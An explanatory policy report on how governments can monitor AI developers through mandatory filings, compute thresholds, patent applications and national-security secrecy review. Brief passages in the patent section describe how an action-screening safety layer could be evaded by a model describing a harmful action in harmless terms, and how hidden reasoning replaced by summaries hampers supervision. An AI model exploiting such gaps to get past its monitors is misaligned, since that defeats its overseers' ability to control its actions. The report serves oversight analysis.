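# Mandatory filings as a way for governments to monitor AI developers

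## What a filing can tell a government about an AI system

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems know more about those systems than governments do. Governments can narrow this gap by requiring developers to report some of what they know. A filing is any document that the law requires a developer to send to a public authority, whether or not the public can read it. Banks, airlines and drug makers have filed reports with regulators for decades, but the requirement is recent for AI developers and differs greatly between China, the European Union and the American states. The value of a filing depends a good deal on timing, because a regulator who learns of a danger after a system's release can prevent less of the harm.

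### The information gap

Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which a small number of companies train at great expense. The developer of such a model knows what data went into it, what safety problems came up during development and how it scored on the company's own tests. Much of this information never leaves the company, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and some of it is proprietary. In 2023, for example, OpenAI published a technical report on its language model GPT-4 that left out the model's size, its hardware, the amount of computation used to train it and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, accepted that a developer may have good reasons to withhold such information,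 such as preventing rivals from copying the model, but objected to leaving that choice to the company alone.

Once a model is released, a government can learn about it from customers who report faults, researchers who probe it, journalists who write about it and competitors who compare it with their own. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) stresses that these sources are missing while a company uses a model only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites mounting evidence that frontier companies already use models internally, sometimes long before the public sees them, and argues that they may have reason to keep their best future systems in-house permanently. Internal versions can also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change code and launch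 training runs.

Officials tend to learn what a model can do when it is released, or after it has done harm. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, in the extreme case, present arrangements could allow a developer to train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone in government knew it existed. The paper uses this warning to argue for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware.

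### Kinds of filing

A patent application describes an invention to a patent office in exchange for a temporary exclusive right. A firm with a new way of spotting tumours on scans has to explain the method to get a patent. A registration puts a developer, model or system on an official list without the authority having to approve anything. New York's RAISE Act will require the largest frontier developers to file a statement with a state office and renew it every two years. A notification follows an event, as when a developer tells the European Commission that a model has passed a certain size. A licence application asks for permission that the authority can refuse. Rocket launches need this kind of prior approval, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the largest training runs might one day need it too. An incident report is filed after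 something has gone wrong. California gives frontier developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, which the law defines by a short list of events. Some laws also require periodic reports, such as the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use that California's largest developers must send the state.

Some of these documents are public and others confidential, which affects what a developer will put in them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) argues for having both. Publication lets academics and civil society help analyze the documents, but public documents can't include trade secrets without seriously harming the developer. Confidential reports can go into more detail, provided that the office receiving them can keep them secure and has staff who can understand them. Winter and Bullock doubt that US state governments generally meet these conditions.

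Every filing is the developer's own account, whereas inspection lets officials see for themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data. Officials can also test systems themselves. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Vendors' statements would have been less authoritative evidence of this.

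Inspection and testing give stronger evidence than filings, but their cost limits how widely governments can use them. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged that regulators could not feasibly audit more than a fraction of AI systems, so they need some way of choosing which ones to audit. Kwon and Casper give another reason to require filings. A bill before the US Congress in 2025 would have let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Officials can make that demand only of a company they already know the law covers, but the company holds the facts that would settle this, such as how much computation it has used. If developers have to file those facts without being asked, officials can identify which companies to inspect.

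### Where the idea came from

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made the early case for monitoring AI systematically. Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Clark at Anthropic, a frontier developer. They began with a run of surprises in which facial recognition, deepfakes (convincing fabricated video) and biased commercial systems had all spread before governments had any means of scrutinising them. The underlying techniques had been in research for well over a decade, and the field constantly produces data about itself through papers, standard tests and records of the computation used. A government that gathered this data continuously could have anticipated the products.

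Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, collecting information that reduces uncertainty about some question, from monitoring, repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. They propose that governments do both for systems already in use, for example by checking them for bias, and for research still under way. They also saw that computation could serve as an early warning. For language models, the amount used in training is closely related to what the finished system can do, so an official who knows where the large training runs are taking place has some idea who will soon have a powerful model. Without such a programme, they predicted, companies would deploy harmful products that governments had no tools to address, surprised legislators would write hurried and imprecise laws, and private interests would pay for monitoring that suited them.

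Filings are almost absent from Whittlestone and Clark's proposal. They say in a footnote that governments should study what is commercially available and should not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer gets, though they allow for confidential exchanges with industry on security. This was reasonable in 2021, because developers published a great deal. The GPT-4 report two years later showed how quickly that could change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which took its definitions of measurement and monitoring from Whittlestone and Clark, concluded that the British government should be able to mandate standardised disclosure, and that it should start by asking frontier developers to tell it when they begin large training runs.

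*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such disclosure might contain. The group came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, which would itself have to report. They wanted reporting to make the risks better known, push developers towards safer practice, and give policymakers enough information about the technology to regulate it sensibly. As evidence of the need, they pointed to early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Their scheme sorts information by who should see it.

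| What developers report | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs; present and expected applications | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; incidents and near misses; signs of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse; security standards; internal review procedures | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

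Only the government receives the information in the first row, because it includes the commercial secrets. A regulator would also learn from it what a model is for. Kolt and colleagues' sample questions on cybersecurity ask whether the developer intends the model for offensive cyber operations, and those on biology ask for a description of the intended users, such as laypeople or a particular research community. Under the other two rows, a developer receives its competitors' safety information only if it contributes its own.

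Kolt and colleagues thought the scheme could start voluntarily or become law, but they identified several risks. Reports can damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. Any law requiring developers to hand over test results might also discourage rigorous testing, since the companies that test most thoroughly have the most to disclose. Their remedies include legal protection for those who report in good faith and penalties for those who misreport. They left open whether a report should be due a fixed number of days before release or when a model reaches some level of capability.

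### Training compute and the thresholds

Legislators have mostly reached for a number that exists earlier than either. Training a model consists of an enormous quantity of arithmetic, which adjusts the model's parameters (another name for its weights) until it performs well on the training data. Training compute is the total count of those operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, and a week has 604,800 seconds:

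3.12 × 10^14 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations

At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. Real runs take longer because no cluster works at its theoretical speed throughout. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone would cost roughly $7 million for the smaller run and $70 million for the larger, using a rental price for newer chips that they call optimistic.

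The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reporting for models above 10^26 operations, and California and New York use that figure to define a frontier developer.

The reasoning behind a compute threshold has three links. More compute lowers a model's loss, the measure of its errors in training and testing, in a regular pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these links is tight, which makes compute a very crude proxy for danger. They defend it as a first filter to identify the few models worth a closer look, with safeguards chosen after further tests. Its main advantage is that developers can estimate it before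 training starts, from the model's design and the quantity of data, and will do so anyway to budget for the run. Capability tests and user counts are only possible later. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because using less compute usually produces a weaker model, and a cloud provider can confirm the amount used without seeing the design. That check seems less useful when the developer owns the data centre.

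*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) is more critical of this approach. It calls the 10^26 threshold arbitrary, argues that researchers are learning to do more with less computation, and notes that most well-known commercial developers do not publish their training compute. According to the outside estimates it collects, GPT-4 (2.2 × 10^25) and Google's Gemini 1.5 (5.0 × 10^25) were above the European threshold of 10^25 but below the American one of 10^26, while Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 3 70B were below both. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above 10^26, but that soon changed, as training compute was growing about fourfold a year.

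A fixed threshold can become too high or too low over time. Better algorithms let smaller training runs produce dangerous models, which is a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips let small firms reach it, which is a reason to raise it. Winter and Bullock would have an agency define the covered models and update the definition. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind a leading system.

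There is also a dispute over whether to count the compute used after the main training run. Work at this stage, such as further training on specialised data, can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. The EU's lawmakers suggested counting it. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, arguing that it usually came to about one per cent of the total. Their argument looks weaker now that developers have begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the main run.

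### Five stages and five questions

A model goes through roughly five stages: idea, training run, internal use, release and incident. Developers file patent applications at the idea stage. A licence application, or notice of a planned run, would come just before training, when the developer knows its budget and what it hopes the model will do but has no test results. Those results exist by the time of internal use, when *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report the model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safety measures around it, and who inside the company is responsible for governing it. Registration is often tied to release. Incident reports come last, although an incident can also happen during internal use.

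In practice, the stages are less distinct. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can drift from experiment to something the staff rely on every day without a clear moment of deployment. They imagine a system that passes an assessment in January, after which the company adjusts it daily through February and gives it access to new tools. By March its abilities may be substantially different, though no single change was large enough to trigger a new report.

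Placing a filing on this line shows how early it comes. Five questions bring out what it is worth when it does:

1. Who must file? California leaves officials to work out which companies its law covers, whereas New York will make the companies come forward.
2. When must they file: before an activity starts, at fixed intervals, or within so many days of an event?
3. What must they state? A form may require a model's intended purpose, its training compute, its test results, or only a summary that the company writes for itself.
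4. Who checks the answers? Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in either the California or the New York law.
5. What may the authority do next?

Filing regimes differ most in what the authority can do with the document. Some authorities can do little beyond keeping it or passing it to another agency, while others can demand more information or forbid the activity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how a regime could move from the first kind to the second. Developers would first notify the regulator of planned frontier training runs. As the risks grew, they would also submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually they might need the regulator's approval before starting.

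## Patent applications: what they reveal about AI and what they omit

Patent applications can reach a government earlier than any other filing. They are detailed, and patent offices eventually publish most of them. But patent law exists to settle who owns an invention, and applicants do not have to say whom it might hurt.

### What an application contains

In the United States, a patent's exclusive right usually lasts 20 years from filing. In return, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for others in the field to understand it and build on it, as Thomas and Murdick (2020) explain in *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, a primer for policymakers. A patent only lets its holder stop others from using the invention. A company can sell a product without patenting it, and a patent office cannot keep a product off the market by rejecting an application.

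Section 112 of the US patent statute, which the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) quotes in *Enablement of Chemical/Biotechnical Applications*, requires the description in a patent application to set out the invention, explain how to make and use it in terms that would enable "any person skilled in the art" to do so, and give the best way the inventor knows of carrying it out. The application ends with the claims, which define what the inventor wants to own. *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), a study by the intellectual-property analytics firm PatentVest, warns that claims are almost always much narrower than the description, so an official trying to understand a technology would mostly read the description.

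An examiner then checks that the invention is new, would not have been obvious to an ordinary practitioner, and has some practical use. The last requirement, called utility, is the closest patent law comes to a test of intended purpose, and it is easy to meet. In an application for a tool that builds customised AI assistants, OpenAI gave the goal as "to make the model faster, more efficient, and use less computational resources", according to The Daily Upside's *As Agentic AI Sweeps Market, OpenAI Seeks Patent for Easy Model Builder*. An official could learn from this that the invention is meant to save computing power, but not whether people will use the assistants to teach children or advise patients.

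The requirements for patent applications do not cover hazards. Thomas and Murdick see this as an advantage for measuring research, because a patent on an AI-controlled robot must describe the robot's technology, while other sources may focus on its commercial, ethical and social implications. A regulator worried about harm would need those other sources.

### The 18-month delay

US law requires the USPTO to keep new patent applications confidential, with exceptions for carrying out other Acts of Congress, one of which has the government review applications for threats to national security. The office publishes an application 18 months after the earliest filing date the applicant relies on (OpenJurist, *35 USC 122*). If an inventor files at home and then abroad a year later, the 18 months run from the home filing. Most patent systems use the same period.

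In 2020, Thomas and Murdick put the average time from patent filing to grant in the United States at just under two years. In China it could take anywhere from less than two years to more than four, because applicants have three years to request an examination.

An American applicant can also keep an application secret for longer. USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* explains that the office will not publish an application at 18 months if the applicant certifies, on the day of filing, that the invention has not been and will not be the subject of an application in any country that publishes at 18 months. The text then becomes public only if the office grants the patent. The applicant must intend not to file abroad, and being undecided is not enough. An applicant who later files abroad must tell the office within 45 days. Many applicants could use this option, since only a little over 40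 per cent of US applications in 2016 had foreign counterparts, according to Thomas and Murdick.

How much the delay matters depends on the speed of the field. One common yardstick for AI is the length of task that a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months, and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), gave roughly four months. At four months:

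18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings, and 2^4.5 ≈ 23

Suppose the best model can do a one-hour task on the day a developer applies for a patent. On this trend, the best model will be able to do a 23-hour task, about three working days, by the time the public can read the application. The increase would be sixfold instead if task length doubled every seven months, which is roughly the rate the testing organisation METR measured over 2019–2025. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, and task length alone is a poor measure of how much harm a model can do. Still, even on the slower trend, officials would be reading about a technique that developers had since put into much more capable models.

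PatentVest found that four of OpenAI's video patents date from 14 February 2024, the day before the company announced its video generator, Sora. An 18-month publication delay from that date would end in August 2025. OpenAI also applied for a patent on Canvas, its writing tool, three days before launching it. Anthropic applied for a patent on an agent that operates a computer's interface in March 2024 and released the feature that October. The patent office granted the patent in August 2025, about five weeks before the 18 months were up, but customers had already been using the feature for ten months.

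### Choosing secrecy instead

Developers can also keep an invention as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. The law protects a trade secret for as long as the holder keeps it confidential, but the holder has no claim against a rival who independently works out the same thing. A patent gives stronger rights for a fixed time and requires the holder to explain the invention to competitors.

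PatentVest thinks OpenAI patents what competitors can see and keeps secret what they can't. A rival could copy the chat window, which millions of people use, but the method for training the model stays on OpenAI's own computers. PatentVest went through all 69 of the company's patent families (a family is the group of documents that protect one invention in different countries or forms) and found none on the architecture, training or evaluation of its main models, and almost nothing on safety. This finding needs some qualification, because the portfolio includes patents on training a speech recogniser and on training models that help search engines match text by meaning. But the information a safety regulator would most want is largely missing.

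Some of the work missing from patent applications has been published elsewhere. OpenAI published its early work on scaling laws and on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. PatentVest points out that publishing an idea prevents anyone from patenting it later. A gap in a company's patents can therefore mean that the company is keeping an idea secret, that it published the idea, or that it filed an application that is still within the 18 months before publication.

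Patent law excludes some AI methods. US courts treat algorithms and mathematical relationships as abstract ideas, which nobody can patent. After the State Street decision in 1998, inventors could patent many such ideas as long as they implemented them on a computer, and applications surged. In the Alice case of 2014, the Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on a generic computer is not enough. Under the guidance in force when Thomas and Murdick wrote, an AI applicant also had to show, for example, an improvement in how the machine works or a contribution to treating a disease. An examiner rejected claims to a system that used a large language model to sort users' questions into transactional and informational ones before answering them, in a decision reproduced on the site Prosecution Insights. The examiner found that the claims covered an abstract idea and did not add significantly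 more.

The European Patent Convention similarly excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patenting, and the European Patent Office has issued guidance on how to patent machine-learning inventions. Such rules favour applications that describe a particular product doing a particular job. A general method that would make every model more capable is harder to patent, and it is also easier to keep secret.

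AI companies file patents largely to defend themselves against lawsuits, according to *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020). A company with a large portfolio can answer a lawsuit with one of its own, and a Google patent lawyer compared the result to mutually assured destruction. Google, Amazon and Facebook asked the Supreme Court in the Alice case to invalidate most software patents while continuing to collect them. At 2020 rates, a large firm paid $12,600 in maintenance fees over the life of a US patent, which is cheap for companies of this size. OpenAI pledged in 2025 to use its patents only defensively, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has said that "patents are for the weak". A company's patents thus partly reflect how much it fears being sued, and officials can learn little from that about the risks of its models.

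### Who files, and how much

*Inventing AI* (2026), by the patent data company IFI Claims, counted AI patent applications by developer for 2025. Samsung had the most worldwide, followed by Huawei, with 1,822, and Google. Apart from Google, the companies best known for frontier models were far behind.

| Developer | US applications, 2025 | Worldwide applications, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | 2,162 |
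| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | none found | none found |
| xAI | none found | none found |

IFI Claims attributes the variety in patent strategies to the pace of the field. In Digital Science's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone*, IFI Claims spokeswoman Lily Iacurci says some companies build robust portfolios, some hold a few defensive patents, and others rely more on trade secrets. DeepSeek surprised stock markets in early 2025 with a cheap model that rivalled ChatGPT, and an official watching patents would have had no warning of it.

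IFI Claims published these numbers in July 2026, when applications first filed after January 2025 could still be confidential, so a count of 2025 filings was probably incomplete. A company's portfolio can also include patents it acquired from others. PatentVest found that Anthropic owns about 17 patent families but originally filed only about one of them, the computer-use patent. The oldest came from IBM. OpenAI acquired 20 of its 69 families by buying two companies, the chip designer Rain and the database firm Rockset. An official who assumed that OpenAI had filed all 69 would conclude that it had been designing chips since 2018, but it filed no applications of its own before mid-2022.

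The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, reaches a similar conclusion using a different count. In *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, it counts 35 filings by OpenAI as of late 2025, compared with 1,083 published patent families on generative AI for Google's parent company, Alphabet. It says OpenAI's patents cover product features rather than the design of foundation models, and infers that the company relies mainly on secrecy and speed.

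### One application, line by line

OpenAI's application US2025348183A1 covers software that lets an AI model operate the programs on a person's computer. It is a fair test of what a patent can tell a regulator, because a system that acts on its own can do damage that a chatbot can't. In the table below, the left column follows PatentVest's summary of the application, and the other two list what a regulator could infer from each element and what it would still have to ask the company.

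| What the application describes | What it suggests about use | What a regulator would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Its title: "Overlay application and techniques for interfacing with a generative response engine" | Very little, since "generative response engine" is OpenAI's patent term for its own model | Which model is this, and what else can it do? |
| A nearly invisible window that floats over whatever program is open | OpenAI wants the agent to work in ordinary programs, not just a browser tab | Are any programs off limits, such as banking or medical records? |
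| Screenshots, which the software sends to the model to get an instruction such as "click here" | The model sees everything on the screen | Who keeps the screenshots, and for how long? |
| Clicks and keystrokes, which the software injects into the real program | The agent acts with the user's own access | Which actions need the user's approval? |
| A way of holding the operating system's attention while driving the program behind | The agent can work in the background | Can the user see what it is doing and stop it? |
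| A safety layer that reads the model's description of its next action and blocks it if it looks dangerous | OpenAI expects the model to propose dangerous actions sometimes | How often does the layer miss one? |
| A small second model that checks whether a click will land on the right button | Misplaced clicks are a known problem | How many still get through? |

The last two rows show that an application can disclose hazards even though the law doesn't require it to. OpenAI describes these hazards because it has invented a remedy for each and wants to patent it. A developer that knows of a hazard but has no remedy has nothing to claim, and so no reason to mention the hazard.

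The safety layer is the most useful disclosure. According to PatentVest, the layer judges an action from the model's written statement of what it is about to do, so a model that described a harmful action in harmless terms might get past it. A specialist official could ask the company whether this can happen, but the answer is not in the application. PatentVest complains that OpenAI's applications generally promise benefits without supplying measurements. According to a companion application, the same software records the screen before and after each action so that the results can be used in future training, which would interest a data protection authority.

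Other OpenAI applications disclose a little more. US20260073295A1 describes a model that reasons step by step in private, uses that reasoning to produce its answer and then discards it, while a cheaper second model writes the summary that the user sees. This matters to anyone who plans to supervise such a system by reading its displayed reasoning. A patent on customised assistants describes an automated evaluator that checks each new assistant against OpenAI's policies before release. PatentVest notes that no person takes part in this check.

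The information in a patent application does not amount to a risk assessment. Patent law does not require applicants to disclose a model's training compute, its scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, how many people will use it, or whether staff already use it inside the company. Examiners also do not check whether its safety features work well.

### Patents as intelligence

A more optimistic view of patents as a source of information depends on reading them in bulk. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, an August 2026 essay on the patent news site IPWatchdog, argues that AI has turned patent databases into perhaps the world's largest open store of technological intelligence. Software can now take in millions of documents through free connections that patent offices provide, and compare them with scientific papers, government grants, job advertisements and company accounts. The essay says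 that portfolios can reveal a company's strategy, financial health, future products, unsolved technical problems, expert staff, and links with suppliers and universities. For instance, a government could ask, without using any classified information, which companies are moving into synthetic biology.

In April 2023, OpenAI applied for a patent on a way of teaching a model to use a computer. A small model learns from hand-labelled video which clicks and key presses cause which changes on the screen. It then labels a huge quantity of ordinary internet video, which is used to train a second model. Under the normal rule, the application had to be public by October 2024, the month in which Anthropic released its own computer-use feature. An official who read it would have had good evidence of where the industry was heading. Hardware applications can be informative too. OpenAI has applied for a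 patent on connecting a processor to more memory chips than the usual design allows, and PatentVest takes this as the clearest sign in the portfolio that the company intends to design its own chips. IPqwery's *Openai Opco, LLC* lists several more of the company's filings with titles about chip arithmetic.

Bulk patent data also shows where a whole field is heading. IFI Claims found that inventions for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, rose from 7 to 15 per cent of US AI applications between its last two studies. WIPO recorded 766 new patent families in 2025 on generative AI for molecules, genes and proteins, up from 397 the year before. An agency responsible for biological risks might reasonably start with those filings.

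The essay's claim that applications often precede products by several years doesn't fit the leading AI developers very well. OpenAI applied for its Sora and Canvas patents within days of launch, so the applications were published about a year and a half after the products came out. Patent data also lags on broad trends. Generative AI patent families roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 18,862 to 37,808, which WIPO attributes to the delayed effect of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Governments knew about ChatGPT long before that effect appeared in the data. The essay asks whether 18 months of confidentiality affects fast-moving industries differently, but leaves the question open.

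The volume of filings can also mislead. By WIPO's count, the largest owner of generative AI patents is the Japanese investment company SoftBank, with 2,985 patent families, virtually all filed in 2023, but few people would rank it as the leading developer of the technology. Thomas and Murdick discuss the suspicion that Chinese subsidies for patent applications encouraged quantity over quality. In 2017, the Chinese patent office granted only 26 per cent of applications from domestic residents, compared with 68 per cent of foreign ones, although Thomas and Murdick thought the quality was improving. Companies also file the same invention several times. PatentVest estimates that OpenAI's 69 families contain only about 35 distinct inventions.

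A keyword search for "chatbot" may miss applications that call the product a generative response engine. A search for "alignment" may return "Alignment in hardware accelerators", an OpenAI title in IPqwery's list that presumably concerns arithmetic on chips rather than AI alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Better software can avoid many of these errors, but it can't recover information that the applicant left out.

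The essay doesn't list hazards among the things patent portfolios reveal. It is written for companies and advises them to review what their patents give away and to consider keeping more inventions secret. If they follow this advice, governments will learn less from patents as the tools for reading them improve. Paul Morgan, commenting below the essay, recalled that Japanese companies were mining patents expertly nearly 50 years ago, so companies have had plenty of time to become cautious about what they disclose.

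### Proposals to use patents for monitoring

Several writers have suggested that governments should learn from AI patents, but almost nothing has been written about using them to watch for dangerous systems. Thomas and Murdick, who come from the research tradition that uses patents to measure innovation, want policymakers to use patent data to see which areas of AI are growing, which countries are active and which organisations produce the key inventions. They also advise care, because the field changes quickly and examiners had not yet assessed most of the recent applications when they wrote.

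The legal scholar Tabrez Ebrahim comes closest to proposing stricter filing. *Professor Tabrez Ebrahim on Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, a summary of his research, discusses inventions that AI systems help to produce, such as a new chemical suggested by a model. The inventor need not mention the model, and the application may describe something nobody has made or tested. Ebrahim worries that AI could produce enough of these applications to strain the patent office, whose examiners can't be expected to spot every fictitious invention. He proposes incentives for inventors to disclose more about their use of AI or, alternatively, a requirement to deposit data. He wants the public to get a fair return for the patent, but the deposited data could also help officials learn what a model had been used to invent.

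A government could also add a question about foreseeable misuse to the application form. But filing is voluntary, so a developer who disliked the question could keep the invention secret, and the patent office would then lose the technical description as well. Ebrahim recognises this trade-off in his proposal and leaves it to later research to find out when inventors would choose secrecy.

Making patent applications compulsory would not solve the problem either, because patents cover inventions, while most of the concern about frontier AI is about models. A developer can train a much more capable model by applying known methods with ten times the computation, without necessarily creating anything new enough to patent. A model may also combine hundreds of techniques, some patented by other companies and some decades old, so no single application would describe the whole system.

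Calvin and Leung suggest using patents to influence developers' behaviour instead. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents to one another on common terms. Those terms could include ethical standards, which a developer would have to meet to gain access to the pool. This would give companies a reason to behave well, but a government would not learn much from it about what they were building. Calvin and Leung also observe that, besides encouraging innovation, governments have an interest in keeping AI inventions that matter to national security secret or reserving them for the state. Officials therefore read patent applications before anyone else can.

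## Secrecy review: when the state reads patent applications for danger

A patent application must describe the invention in detail, which is a problem when the invention is a weapon. The US government first responded with secrecy orders in the First World War and issued them again in the Second. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes how Congress made the practice permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. At the time, the peace treaty with Japan was about to end the government's wartime powers, which would have automatically made the secret patents public.

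Under the Act, officials can read a patent application soon after it arrives, without waiting 18 months for publication. They read it only to judge whether publication would endanger national security, and they can act on what they find.

### From application to secrecy order

The Act now forms sections 181 to 188 of the U.S. Code's patent law, a chapter titled *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. A small group at the patent office screens each new application against a list of sensitive subjects. The next step depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because it paid for the research. If it does, the Commissioner of Patents must order secrecy when the head of the interested agency decides that publication might harm national security.

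Agencies can read a private patent application on the mere possibility of harm, but they need a firmer judgement to suppress it. If the Commissioner thinks that publication "might" be detrimental to national security, he opens the application to the defence agencies. Section 181 names the Secretary of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose work has since passed to the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and lets the President designate others. The Department of Homeland Security joined in 2003. Everyone who reads the application signs a dated acknowledgement, which stays in the file. If an agency concludes that publication "would be" detrimental, it notifies the Commissioner, who must issue a secrecy order.

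The order stops the patent office from publishing the application or granting the patent, and restricts the applicant from disclosing the invention. The mildest orders ban exports but let the owner disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes, according to *Invention Secrecy*, a collection of documents kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation. The strictest orders classify the application, which means it must be stored securely and not disclosed at all.

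An order lasts up to a year. The Commissioner renews it for another year each time the agency affirms that the national interest still requires it, and the Act sets no limit on the number of renewals. In wartime, orders continue until a year after hostilities end, and in a national emergency, until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950 kept orders in force without annual renewal until 1979.

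An applicant can petition to have the secrecy order removed and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks these petitions are unlikely to succeed, because the applicant may not know why the agencies objected. Anyone who discloses the invention despite the order can lose the right to a patent, forfeit any claim against the government over the invention, and face a fine or up to two years in prison.

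The Act provides for compensation, but only from when the application would otherwise have been ready for grant. If the applicant and the agency can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued the US Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 the following year.

Section 184 stops inventors from avoiding the review by applying abroad. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence from the Commissioner to apply for a patent in another country, unless six months have passed since they applied in the United States. An inventor who applies abroad without a required licence can lose the American patent. The Commissioner can refuse the licence, but inventors don't need one to build or use the invention.

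### How many orders there are

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. The patent office reports the number each year, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects the figures.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | Withdrawn | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
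| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The only figures found for 2025 come from a weaker source, an online essay called *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, which is dated 2024 but has evidently been updated since. It reports 102 new secrecy orders, 30 withdrawn and 6,543 in force. Adding the new orders to the 2024 total and subtracting the withdrawn ones gives exactly 6,543.

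The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024. No private inventors, defined in these statistics as those who worked without government support, received an order that year. In 1991, private inventors received 506 of the 774 new orders, on subjects that included semiconductors and software.

Very few applications lead to a secrecy order. Squires (2026), the patent office's director, told Congress that the office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025, 2 per cent more than the year before. At that volume, about one application in 1,300 led to an order in 2024, and one in 4,700 in 2025.

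The screening that produces these orders is quick. In 2025, the Trump administration cited the patent office's security work as a reason for excluding its examiners from collective bargaining, and their union went to court. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), the union said that just 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners do the screening, as a side duty, and spend little more than two minutes on each of 600,000 applications a year:

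600,000 × 2 minutes = 20,000 hours, or about 800 hours for each of the 25

The union had an interest in making the work look minor. It also said that only about 50 applications a year are placed under a secrecy order, which was roughly true in 2020 but far too low for 2024. Still, two minutes is plausible for checking an application's subject against a list, though too short to work out how an unfamiliar invention could be misused.

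The White House and the unions also disagreed about who assesses whether releasing an invention could harm national security. The White House said the patent office does, Government Executive (2025) reported. The unions replied that the office only refers applications to the agencies that make the assessment. Section 181 mostly supports the unions, since the Commissioner forms a preliminary opinion and the agencies decide.

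### The duty to report nuclear inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act does not apply to inventors who never file for a patent. Congress closed this gap for nuclear technology in Section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2181). It requires anyone who makes an invention "useful in the production or utilization of special nuclear material or atomic energy" to send the Atomic Energy Commission a complete description within 180 days, unless a patent application filed in that time describes the invention. Special nuclear material means plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium.

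The 180 days start when the inventor first discovers, or first has reason to believe, that the invention has a nuclear use. Suppose a chemist develops a membrane for purifying industrial gases and realises on 10 January that it could also enrich uranium. She has until 9 July to report it or apply for a patent, even if she made the membrane years earlier and never intends to use it on uranium.

If she applies for a patent, the patent office must notify the Commission instead. It has to report every application it believes discloses such an invention and give the Commission access to it. The Commission keeps the documents confidential, with narrow exceptions. It was also one of the agencies with inspection rights under the Invention Secrecy Act, so it could ask for a secrecy order on what it read.

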